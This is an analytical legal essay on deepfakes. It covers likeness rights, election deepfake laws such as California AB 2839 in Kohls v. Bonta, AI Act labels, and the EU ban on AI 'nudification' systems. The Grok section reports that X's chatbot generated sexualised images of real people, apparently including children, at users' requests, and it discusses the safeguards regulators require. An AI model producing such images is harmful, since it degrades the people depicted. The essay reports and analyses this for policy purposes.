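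Periods of 50 or 70 years make sense for copyright, which is supposed to reward people for creating things, but that reason doesn't apply to a person's face. A long property right would also let heirs charge for, or refuse, a documentary's reconstruction of a politician's speech decades later. The German combination is better because its short general period protects grieving relatives, while its rule against grave distortion can continue for as long as a fake could seriously degrade the dead person's memory.

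Treating likeness as property also favours people whose faces are already valuable. Zinta's 25-year career and Haasan's goodwill helped show why they needed urgent orders. The person in the group chat has no such goodwill, which A&O Shearman lists as the first thing a claimant must prove in an English claim of passing off. IANS names the cricketers Gautam Gambhir and Sunil Gavaskar and the actors Allu Arjun and Kajol among recent claimants in Delhi. Such people can pay lawyers to compile hundreds of links and return to court when new ones appear.

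Indian courts could apply Article 21 to anyone, because privacy and dignity do not depend on fame, but most people are held back by the cost of going to court. Spain's presumption of harm makes a case easier to prove, and a complaint to a data-protection authority avoids court fees, but neither identifies the person who posted the picture. To find out, a private person usually needs the police or a court order against the platform, and someone has to pay for that order before there is an identified defendant from whom to recover the money.

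## Fakes of politicians: satire, elections and labels, 2019–2026

Reputation is a weaker reason for restricting speech when the person in the fake holds public office. Voters need to be able to criticise the people who govern them, and officials have long used laws on honour to prevent this. Several Latin American countries had *desacato* laws, which made it a crime to insult a public official. In the mid-1990s the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights concluded that such laws violate the American Convention. Officials should tolerate more criticism than other people, but these laws gave them extra protection from it.

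Europe had similar laws. In 2008 a French protester, Hervé Eon, held up a placard with a crude phrase that President Sarkozy had recently said to a member of the public. French courts convicted him of insulting the president and gave him a suspended €30 fine. In *Eon v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction violated his right to free expression, because even a token criminal penalty could deter satire about public affairs.

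Officials can abuse a law against political deepfakes by calling a joke a deception or a genuine recording a fake. *Freedom of expression meets deepfakes* (Barber, 2023) discusses both. Bruno Sartori, a Brazilian comedian, makes satirical deepfakes of anti-democratic politicians and knows that his enemies would like to lump his work with malicious fakes so that they can shut him down. Barber also expects that technical tools may soon be unable to detect fakes. People would then judge a video of a politician taking a bribe partly by what they already thought of the politician, and an official who really took the money could ask a regulator to remove the evidence. Orders that cover future posts, such as the one the Delhi High Court made for the MP Kangana Ranaut, make both kinds of abuse easier because no judge has looked at the particular picture first.

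### A candidate's reputation and the voters' interest

The councillor in the fake bribery video has a right to reputation. Voters have a separate interest in choosing without being deceived, and a fake can harm either without harming the other. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. The calls did little harm to Biden's reputation, but they could have kept people from voting. A fake video of the councillor pulling a child from a river would also mislead voters, while improving the councillor's reputation.

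A law that protects reputation should let the councillor sue over the bribery video but has no reason to cover the river rescue, while a law that protects voters has to cover both. The law protecting voters should also apply when candidates consent to a fake or make the fake themselves, because voters are just as misled.

American legislatures have mostly combined protecting candidates' reputations with protecting voters from deception. California's first law on election deepfakes, passed in 2019, applied to people who acted with actual malice and meant either to injure a candidate's reputation or to deceive a voter. Later laws went further. Singapore has focused more on protecting voters. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) describes its ban on online election advertising that realistically but falsely represents a candidate. The ban applies whether or not the fake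 flatters the candidate.

| Law | What it restricts | Interest behind it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Distributing realistic fakes of candidates, officials or voting equipment around an election | Reputation, electoral prospects and confidence in results | Unconstitutional, according to a federal trial judge; the order protects only the named plaintiffs |
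| California AB 2655 (2024) | Large platforms leaving up deceptive fakes of candidates | Reputation and electoral prospects | Overridden by federal law, according to the same judge; California has appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | Recklessly distributing deceptive media about candidates | Reputation, electoral prospects and voting behaviour | Permanently blocked by a federal judge |
| Minnesota § 609.771 (2023) | Distributing deepfakes to influence an election | The candidate and the result | In force, with challenges under way |
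| Singapore's advertising ban (2024) | Realistic false representations of candidates in online election advertising | Accuracy, whoever benefits | In force |

### *Kohls v. Bonta*

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

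AB 2839 barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing fake audio or video that showed a candidate doing or saying something invented and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The ban covered digitally created or altered material that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. Similar rules protected election officials, ballots and voting machines. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satire was allowed only with a label stating that its maker had manipulated it for satire or parody.

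Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked most of the law in October 2024. On 29 August 2025, he held in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that all of it violated the First Amendment. Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections and that deepfakes threatened that interest. He struck the law down because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate.

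Mendez suggested several alternatives. The state could punish only false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could limit the right to sue to candidates who had suffered real harm. It could also pay for public education, or rely on fact-checking and replies. California's expert had testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. Mendez gave more weight to the plaintiffs' expert, who pointed to X's chatbot Grok and its Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts.

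California had also argued that AB 2839 resembled laws on defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has long allowed. Mendez rejected the comparison. Defamation law compensates people for injury to their reputation, whereas AB 2839 applied to material that was merely likely to cause harm. It also protected electoral prospects, which are not part of reputation, and let almost anyone bring a claim, including political opponents who wanted to harass a satirist.

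This last point is the best in the judgment. If the wrong is an attack on the councillor's reputation, a stranger who saw the video has no reason to collect damages. Mendez is less persuasive when he objects that the law covered fakes that hurt candidates but not those that helped them, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. Defamation law makes the same distinction, because praise doesn't harm a reputation. But California also claimed to be protecting voters, and that purpose gives no reason to leave out flattering fakes, so neither purpose could justify the whole law.

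Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake of a candidate promising open borders might please her supporters and repel other voters, so a creator trying to obey the law could not predict whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody, the video that had started the case.

### What *United States v. Alvarez* protects

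Mendez relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) for the principle that even a deliberate lie can have constitutional protection. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had told a public meeting that he was a retired marine with the Medal of Honor. Both claims were false, and prosecutors charged him under a law against false claims to military decorations. The Court struck down the law six to three, but the six justices in the majority did not agree on the reasons.

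Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that a statement loses protection simply because it is false. In his view, laws on fraud and defamation are valid because they punish lies that also cause legally recognised harm. He thought the government had not shown that ridicule and correction were inadequate in Alvarez's case, and suggested an online list of genuine medal winners.

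Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, asked instead whether the law did disproportionate harm to speech, given its purpose and the alternatives. He noted that valid laws against lying usually require proof of specific harm to identifiable people. He also warned that political lies are a difficult subject for criminal law. Such lies may well influence voters, but a government could use prosecutions against its opponents.

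Alvarez lied about himself, and no particular person lost their reputation as a result, whereas whoever fabricated the bribery video lied about the councillor. *Alvarez* therefore stops a state from banning political fakes just because they are false, but it gives little help to a defendant who knowingly destroys someone's reputation.

Mendez's October 2024 ruling went too far in protecting deliberate lies. In a passage quoted in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Judge blocks Newsom's new 'anti-parody' law*, he wrote that the First Amendment would protect even "knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm", and cited the protection of "deliberate lies about the government". But lies about the government are different from lies about an official, who can recover damages for a deliberate defamatory lie even under *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The 2025 judgment is more careful, because it accepts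 that AB 2839 could validly apply to defamatory or fraudulent fakes.

### Platforms, Hawaii and Minnesota

California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). X, Rumble (a video platform) and others challenged the law. Judge Mendez held that it is overridden by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025).

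Legal Newsline reported that the judge did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech. The judgment is therefore an obstacle for states, but not for Congress, which can create exceptions to its own statute. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December.

Hawaii's Act 191 was even less likely to survive. It banned distributing deceptive media in "reckless disregard" of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of "changing the voting behavior of voters" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Most political speech is meant to change how people vote. On 30 January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park held that the law discriminated by content and speaker, and permanently blocked it. In *Regulating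 Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as an important victory for satire.

Minnesota's law remains in force. It makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media to influence voters in the 90 days before an election, according to *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. The offence applies only if the person shown did not consent, which brings the law a little closer to protecting an individual.

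Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked for an injunction against Minnesota's political deepfake law. The trial judge refused, partly because viewers would not believe Kohls's labelled parodies were real, so the law did not threaten him. On 9 February 2026 the federal appeal court for the region upheld the refusal. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed, and that the judges thought this delay was inconsistent with an urgent need for protection.

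X Corp. sued separately in 2025, arguing that the Minnesota law violated the Constitution and conflicted with Section 230. In July the court paused the constitutional claims but let the Section 230 claim continue, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December Judge Laura Provinzino refused to rule in X's favour. According to FindLaw, she found that X had not shown that the law had injured it or was likely to, since X itself was unlikely to distribute deepfakes recklessly.

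X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. None of these rulings decides whether the law is constitutional. The law has survived so far because its challengers acted too late or could not show that it threatened them.

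A guest on MPR News (2026) contrasted California's election law with a Minnesota law on AI-generated intimate images. The California law restricted political speech, which American courts protect most strongly, so the Minnesota law should be easier to defend. This is also one reason for a state that wants to protect people from deepfakes to begin with sexual ones.

### The same law in Strasbourg

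European judges would examine AB 2839 differently. They have no separate rule that makes almost every distinction between viewpoints unlawful, and they usually review how a law applied to a particular person instead of striking down the whole statute. They would start with the three-part test. Mala stresses in *Digital Gatekeepers* that this test requires any restriction on speech to be exceptional. The law's reference to "electoral prospects" could be too vague to pass the first step. Protecting reputation would satisfy the second step, and protecting voters probably would too, since the European Convention also guarantees free elections.

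The result would then depend on the fake. Kohls would have a strong claim under the 2012 criteria, because his video concerned a presidential candidate, mocked her politics and carried a label. If someone had forged a recording of Harris accepting a bribe and passed it off as genuine, the same criteria would mostly favour her.

One European case involved something close to an election deepfake. Shortly before Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, a lawyer, Sergey Salov, obtained a forged edition of a parliamentary newspaper reporting that President Kuchma had died, and passed copies to a few people. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended five-year sentence. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court found that this violated his freedom of expression. Salov had not produced the forgery, it had reached few people, and the Convention does not forbid people to discuss information that they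 suspect may be untrue. His position resembles that of the neighbours who shared the councillor's video, and whoever printed the newspaper would have had a much weaker case.

In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), the European Court also accepted that candidates may need a quick remedy during a campaign. Polish law gives courts 24 hours to rule on complaints about false election material. The Court still found a violation, because the Polish courts had too readily treated a local candidate's criticisms as lies. For the councillor, this suggests that a judge could order a forged video removed before polling day, after examining the evidence properly.

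### Why a fake might deserve protection

Barber rejects two simple rules. The first is that deepfakes deserve no protection because they are fake by definition. This would ban *In the Event of Moon Disaster*, an educational film in which a simulated President Nixon announces the deaths of the Apollo 11 astronauts. The second rule protects "overt" deepfakes, whose makers want viewers to know they are fake, but lets the state act against "covert" ones, whose makers hide the fakery.

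Barber first defends the second rule on philosophical grounds. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural meaning from the kind that speakers intend. Wet paving stones mean that it has been raining, but if somebody has wetted them with a hose, they only appear to mean it. A person who says that it has rained means that it has, whether or not this is true. Like the hosed stones, a covert deepfake imitates a trace of an event, and its maker does not openly tell the audience anything. On this view the deepfake expresses nothing, so freedom of expression does not protect it.

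Barber thinks the rule fails in practice. Somebody has to decide which recordings are covert fakes and which are genuine, and political loyalties may influence that decision. Fakes also change category. *Moon Disaster* has appeared on conspiracy websites, and anyone who reposts a deceptive video can add "this may or may not be genuine, what do you think?" and claim to be expressing an opinion. Barber concludes that deepfakes raise few new questions of principle, and that states should treat defamation, fraud or harassment by deepfake much as they treat the older forms, with the usual risks of abuse.

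Political deepfakes can be valuable. Yavuz and Vermeulen (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence for human rights*, describe how the Pakistani politician Imran Khan used deepfakes to give campaign speeches while he was in prison. In the American project *Unfinished Votes*, a simulation of Joaquin Oliver, who died in a school shooting at 17, asked people to vote for gun control on his behalf. The web series *Sassy Justice* featured fictionalised versions of public figures in stories about a local journalist. Yavuz and Vermeulen want proportionate rules that limit misuse while leaving room for such work.

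These examples support different exceptions. Khan chose to make his speeches, so a ban on every fake made without its subject's consent would not affect them. The same ban could end *Sassy Justice*, because few politicians would agree to appear in satire.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, compared how the laws of five countries and the EU treat AI-generated speech. They ranked the United States most protective of speech, but warned that its patchwork of state laws on political deepfakes could change this. They also criticised the EU's vague rules on "systemic risk" and South Korea's strict use of defamation law, which has curtailed speech online. South Korea can punish even true statements as defamation unless they serve the public interest.

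The criticism of vague laws and of Korean defamation law is well founded. But the ranking measures how well each country protects speech, so it is less useful for deciding what a state owes the councillor. A country that gave victims of forged videos no remedy could still rank very high.

Who decides what is false may matter more than how strict a law looks. Of the 409 laws, policies and proposals on online information that Abbas and colleagues examined, 104 give some body the power to decide what is true or false. Ministers or government agencies commonly make the first decision, and courts become involved only on appeal. Prison sentences are possible under 59% of the measures, but only 26% allow an order to publish a correction.

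Judges have begun to resist such powers. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that let an official unit identify false information about the Indian government, and in November 2025 Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal ban on false information. The dataset covers much more than deepfakes, but the same conflict of interest arises when a minister can decide whether a video of a colleague taking a bribe is fake.

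### When the fake is realistic, deceptive and about a named person

This gives the maker of the bribery video little defence. Barber's worry about political judgement is a strong objection to automatic filters and decisions by officials, but a much weaker one when a court hears evidence about one recording. A judge can ask where the councillor was that evening, who first posted the video and whether an original file exists. Courts answer similar questions when someone disputes a signature.

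The invitation to "decide for yourself" doesn't excuse the video either. Defamation law has long held people responsible for repeating an accusation, even when they present it as a rumour. That rule needs an exception for neighbours who shared the video in good faith, but not for its forger.

The usual arguments for tolerating false opinions also apply poorly here. John Stuart Mill thought that people understand the truth better when they have to defend it against error. If someone wrongly argues that the councillor favours developers, voters can examine the reasons. A forged recording gives them invented evidence instead, and the councillor can do little except deny it, as a guilty councillor would.

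A defensible law would therefore cover only knowing forgeries that seriously harm someone's reputation, like the invented statute that the councillor relied on under the Covenant. Only the person depicted could sue, and they would have to prove the fabrication in court. Mendez's own suggestion, to limit claims to candidates harmed by unprotected false speech, is similarly narrow. Such a law would add little to the substance of defamation, but it could provide a faster hearing and a way to identify the uploader. Fake polling dates and voice-cloned calls telling people to stay at home need a separate election law, which should apply whether or not the fake damages anyone's reputation.

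### Labels as a milder measure

If a label can prevent the harm, a state has no good reason to remove the video. The EU's AI Act relies on labels for most deepfakes. As Mala explains, the Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. This is wider than any right to reputation, which would not protect a place.

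Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required deployers (people or organisations that use an AI system) to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. If the work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose this, but can do so in a way that does not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Labelling a fake does not make it lawful if another rule forbids it.

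Article 50's rule for satire is much gentler than California's. Mendez found that California's label would often fill the whole screen, and said that it would "kill the joke". Under Article 50, a notice in the credits or beside the video might be enough. But people can repost a video without the notice, as Musk did with the Harris parody. A small permanent mark inside the picture would be a reasonable compromise. The word "evidently" may also cause trouble, because satire is most likely to fool people when its purpose is not obvious.

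Article 50 has a larger gap for the councillor, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A political consultant who made the bribery video would have to label it, but a resident with a grudge might not. Somebody who wants voters to believe a forgery is also unlikely to label it, so the duty will mostly affect people who don't intend to deceive.

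Experiments suggest that labels help but do not always remove a fake's influence. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in the UK different versions of BuzzFeed's Obama video. More viewers were unsure what to believe than were deceived. The share who were unsure fell from over a third to just over a quarter when the video ended by revealing the trick. However, the video was well known, and some viewers may have recognised it.

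Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. Most participants, including people who said they believed the warning, still relied on the confession when they answered questions about the person's guilt.

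These experiments were fairly small, and the researchers could not rule out that participants used the video because they thought they were meant to. Viewers may also react differently to a politician they already like or dislike. But the results weaken the assumption in *Kohls v. Bonta* that correction will usually be enough. They matter most for the councillor, because a mistaken belief about guilt is the injury the right to reputation covers. A court with evidence of this effect could reasonably order the removal of a forged confession or bribery video even if the platform offered to label it.

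The same evidence would not justify removing satire, which can change what people think of a politician without deceiving anyone. If influence alone justified a ban, officials could suppress the most effective jokes about themselves. The state should have to show that viewers still hold a false belief about something the politician did. It could not show that for the video of the councillor singing to a sack of cash, and the law should require at most a small notice on it.

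## Grok and the EU ban on AI systems that make intimate fakes, 2025–2026

In December 2025 xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a short instruction, and Grok would post an altered copy in the same public thread. People soon used it to undress and sexualise strangers, including children.

Making and spreading a sexual deepfake had usually taken four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). On X, the photograph was often already there, and Grok published the fake as soon as it had made it.

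The laws passed since 2019 mostly deal with one person at a time, such as whoever made, posted or viewed a fake. In the Grok case, companies controlled by Elon Musk supplied the tool and ran the network, so they could stop the abuse by changing either one for every user at once.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days from late December. It classified them, scaled up the results and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

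CCDH did not examine users' instructions or the original photographs, so it could not separate altered pictures of real people from invented ones. It also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. The estimate for children is large for an 11-day period, but it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by roughly a fifth in either direction.

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop users from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. According to an audit of 43 incidents cited by Fontana and colleagues, charging for image generation made money from the feature without addressing the danger.

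### What the Delft researchers counted

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied what happened after these restrictions. X had refused their request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives researchers a way to study the risks of large platforms. So they set up ten accounts that retrieved Grok's latest public replies at random times of day.

Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, researchers collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. One of the researchers checked all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with an available image. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the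 person in the image. Without those, the figure is 2.94%.

The Delft figure is not directly comparable with CCDH's estimate that about two thirds of the images were sexualised. CCDH counted every sexualised image, while the Delft researchers counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok had carried out. The gap between the two figures is therefore not evidence that X's restrictions had nearly solved the problem. The Delft researchers have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they cannot say whether abuse rose or fell. They did find cases throughout the period, and on one day the share was slightly above 6%.

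The true figure could be noticeably higher than 3%. To test the AI model, three researchers checked 200 conversations, only 100 of which it had labelled as harmless. If 1% of the roughly 47,400 conversations it did not flag were mislabelled, the total would rise by almost a third. On the other hand, a single person made the final decisions, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone in the pictures had refused consent. They also could not see private use of Grok or conversations that users had deleted.

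A single person was the target in 85.9% of the confirmed abusive conversations. An AI model classified 80.9% of all targets as feminine-looking and also sorted targets by public role.

| Target's apparent role | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Content creator | 25.1% |
| Celebrity | 23.9% |
| Private individual | 22.7% |
| Adult content creator | 6.2% |
| Politician | 5.3% |
| Other | 16.7% |

The gender figures are much more reliable than the role figures. When the researchers checked a sample, the model had identified apparent gender correctly 99.5% of the time but public role only 52% of the time. They call their figure for private individuals conservative because the model may have put some private people into other categories. But it could also have labelled other people as private individuals, so the safest conclusion is that many of the victims were not celebrities.

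The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56.2% of cases, and the nine most active for 20.3%, so suspending or prosecuting a small group would have prevented a good deal of abuse. But the other 669 users appeared only once, and police are unlikely to pursue each of them. Changing what Grok would produce looks much more practical for those cases.

### The investigations of X

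The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the DSA in January 2026 over the risk that Grok spreads manipulated sexual images and possibly child sexual abuse material. On 3 December, almost a year after the images appeared, Vergnolle (2026) still described the outcome as yet to come in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

The DSA requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their own services create. X had published three annual reports on these risks, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. One of X's reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a newspaper report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

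In the United Kingdom, Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. It could examine what people shared on X, but it explained the following month that the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's stand-alone service.

### What the EU ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deals with the AI system itself. It mainly simplifies the AI Act and postpones some of its obligations, but it also adds two practices to those that Article 5 of the Act prohibits. One concerns child sexual abuse material, and the other concerns realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent.

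The new rules treat the people who supply AI systems differently from those who use them.

| Who | When the ban on intimate fakes applies |
|---|---|
| Provider of a system intended to make them | Whenever the provider puts it on the market or into service |
| Provider of any other system | If such fakes are a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
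| Deployer | Only if the deployer uses the system for the purpose of making such fakes |
| Someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes | Not a deployer under the AI Act, so other laws have to apply |

A dedicated "nudify" app falls into the first group, while a general image generator would normally fall into the second. The provider of a general generator breaks the rule only if users can produce intimate fakes "without requiring significant technical modification" and the safeguards are inadequate. Because the rule uses the word "reproducible", a single strange output should not make a system unlawful, but a method that works whenever somebody tries it probably would.

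The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the fakes, taking into account misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, and the provider must also correct misuse that people observe or report. A non-binding recital gives examples of safeguards, such as removing sexual images from training data, training the system to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or detecting users who repeatedly try to make such fakes. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the fakes or make them sufficiently unlikely.

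The rule for deployers is narrower because they break the ban only if they make an intimate fake deliberately. An advertising agency would break it by deliberately making a fake nude of a rival's employee, even if it had to get round good safeguards. Using a poorly protected image generator to make pictures of shoes is allowed under the ban, and an agency that gets a nude by accident doesn't break it either.

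A person who turns a holiday photograph into a nude for a group chat probably does not count as a deployer. The ban could apply to the company that supplied the app, but the victim would need criminal law or a civil claim to act against the person who made the image. The regulation leaves both available.

### Realism and consent

The ban applies even if a caption says the nude is fake. According to the recital, "realistic" means the material shows the person's face, voice or body credibly. The setting need not be believable, and the body need not match the real one, so a photorealistic nude of someone standing on the moon would count. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, so the exaggerated painted figures in Otto Mühl's *Apocalypse* would probably have fallen outside it.

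The ban also covers a fake that shows somebody simply standing naked, which may fall outside the offence in the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women. The ban does not cover partial nudity if the intimate parts are hidden. The recital lists those parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

This definition leaves out much of what made Grok notorious. Neither CCDH nor the Delft researchers counted only pictures that met it, so an unknown but probably large share of the images they counted would fall outside the ban. English law covers more, because its definition of an intimate image can include a picture of someone in underwear. The EU's definition is easier for a company to apply and lets clothes shops offer virtual swimwear try-ons. But a sexualised picture of someone in very little clothing can degrade them in much the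 same way as a nude, and the victim may see no important difference.

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. Posting a photograph online is not enough, and agreeing to one fake does not cover another. A company may still offer a tool for making intimate images of people who want them, but under the recital, it should have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent, which a box where the user says that somebody else has agreed cannot provide.

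The rule about existing sexual material is less clear. Under the ban, a system does not "manipulate" such material if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. This sensibly excludes brightening a picture or changing its background. Read literally, however, it might also exclude the original kind of deepfake, which puts an actress's face on a performer in an existing pornographic video, because the swap changes neither the body's exposure nor the sexual activity.

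The literal reading would defeat the purpose of the ban, and a court could avoid it by holding that the system *generates* new material of the actress, who did not appear in the original. The performer whose body remains would have a harder case. It would help if the Commission's guidelines settled the point expressly, because makers of face-swap apps have a reason to prefer the literal reading.

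### Recital 14 as a three-part test

The regulation's fourteenth recital briefly justifies the limits that both new prohibitions place on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It states, in the usual order, that the limits are prescribed by law, pursue legitimate aims, respect the essence of the rights they restrict and are proportionate. It also names the rights in the EU Charter that the prohibitions protect.

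| Charter article | Right | How it bears on intimate fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human dignity | Degradation, whether or not anyone believes the picture |
| 3(1) | Physical and mental integrity | Psychological harm to the person shown |
| 4 | Freedom from torture and inhuman or degrading treatment | The most serious abuse, especially of children |
| 7 | Private and family life | Control over one's intimate life and image |
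| 8 | Protection of personal data | Use of a recognisable face or voice as raw material |
| 21 | Non-discrimination | Abuse that falls mainly on one group |
| 23 | Equality between women and men | The same point, applied to sex |
| 24 | Rights of the child | Child sexual abuse material |

The list covers the rights behind both prohibitions, so not every right on it supports the ban on fakes of adults. Article 24 cannot support that ban because it protects children's rights. Article 4 would support it only in extreme cases, because courts set a high threshold for degrading treatment. The case for banning fakes of adults rests on dignity, integrity, private life, personal data and equality.

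The list does not include honour or reputation. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the list is not exhaustive and neither term appears in the Charter. But the lawmakers also left them out of two recitals. The recital on the harm to victims refers to dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life, and the one on national remedies refers to rights to image, privacy and dignity.

Reputation would also have been a poor basis for the ban, because the rule can be broken without anyone coming to believe a falsehood about a particular person. A provider can break it before anyone has used its app, and a deployer can break it by making a picture that nobody else ever sees. An argument from equality does not depend on an individual victim, so it fits Öhman's objection to the practice as a whole.

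The ban easily meets the first part of the test, that the law be clear, for apps that advertise undressing people. The definition of intimate parts is detailed, and the provider knows what the app is for. The duty on general systems is much less precise, and the recital does not discuss this. The law's aim, the second part of the test, is hard to dispute because Article 52 of the Charter allows limits that protect the rights of others.

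Most of recital 14 concerns proportionality. According to the recital, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, applies only where the system increases nudity or explicitness, and excludes consensual images. Providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. These limits make the ban far narrower than the "generic bans" on sites and systems that the UN Human Rights Committee rejects. A general image generator can stay on the market and still make almost everything it made before.

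But the recital does not explain why milder measures would fail. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gives the best explanation in the European Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. She called it "not nearly enough" to remove pictures after they have hurt someone or to disclose that they are fake. Her point about removal fits the accounts of victims of intimate image abuse, who told McGlynn and colleagues that they feared pictures would resurface. Labels also do not help when a picture harms someone whether or not viewers believe it is real.

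The recital also leaves out satire. Unlike English law, which has a defence of reasonable excuse, the ban has no exception for art or public interest. A professional artist who used AI to make a realistic nude of a prime minister would apparently break the rule for deployers, even if the work made a serious political point. The loss to political debate is small, because the artist could still draw a caricature or show the politician clothed. But a court might have to read an exception into the ban in an unusual case, and it would have been better if lawmakers had said when one applies.

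The ban also complicates safety testing. The prohibition on child sexual abuse material allows for defences in national law that can cover such testing, but the prohibition on intimate fakes of adults has no such clause. A company can usually test its safeguards with pictures of volunteers who have given explicit consent, as Baroness Owen suggested in the British debate. An independent researcher testing whether a system protects famous people in particular would find it harder to rely on consent.

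### Vague safeguards and open models

A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever basis applies to it. With fines this large, the vagueness of "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" is a concern. The article and the recital also set slightly different standards, since the article requires measures that reliably prevent the fakes and the recital accepts measures that make them sufficiently unlikely.

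A cautious company might refuse every request that involves nudity, including requests from painters, doctors and sex educators, whose work the ban does not cover. The recital expressly protects medical uses, non-realistic art and pictures that do not show an identifiable person, but it cannot require a company to offer them.

The law's wording, criticised as vague, has a fair defence. If the law named particular filters, it would soon be out of date, and companies could install them without checking whether they worked. Under the current wording, a regulator can test whether an ordinary user can repeatedly get the system to make an intimate fake of a real person. The duty also falls on companies that can pay for legal and technical advice, so some imprecision is easier to accept than it would be in a criminal law for the general public. But small developers have to meet the duty too, and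 they need worked examples.

The British offence of making or supplying such tools takes a similar approach, with a defence of taking "all reasonable steps". The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on it. The main difference is that regulators enforce the EU ban through orders and fines, where uncertainty is less serious than in a prosecution.

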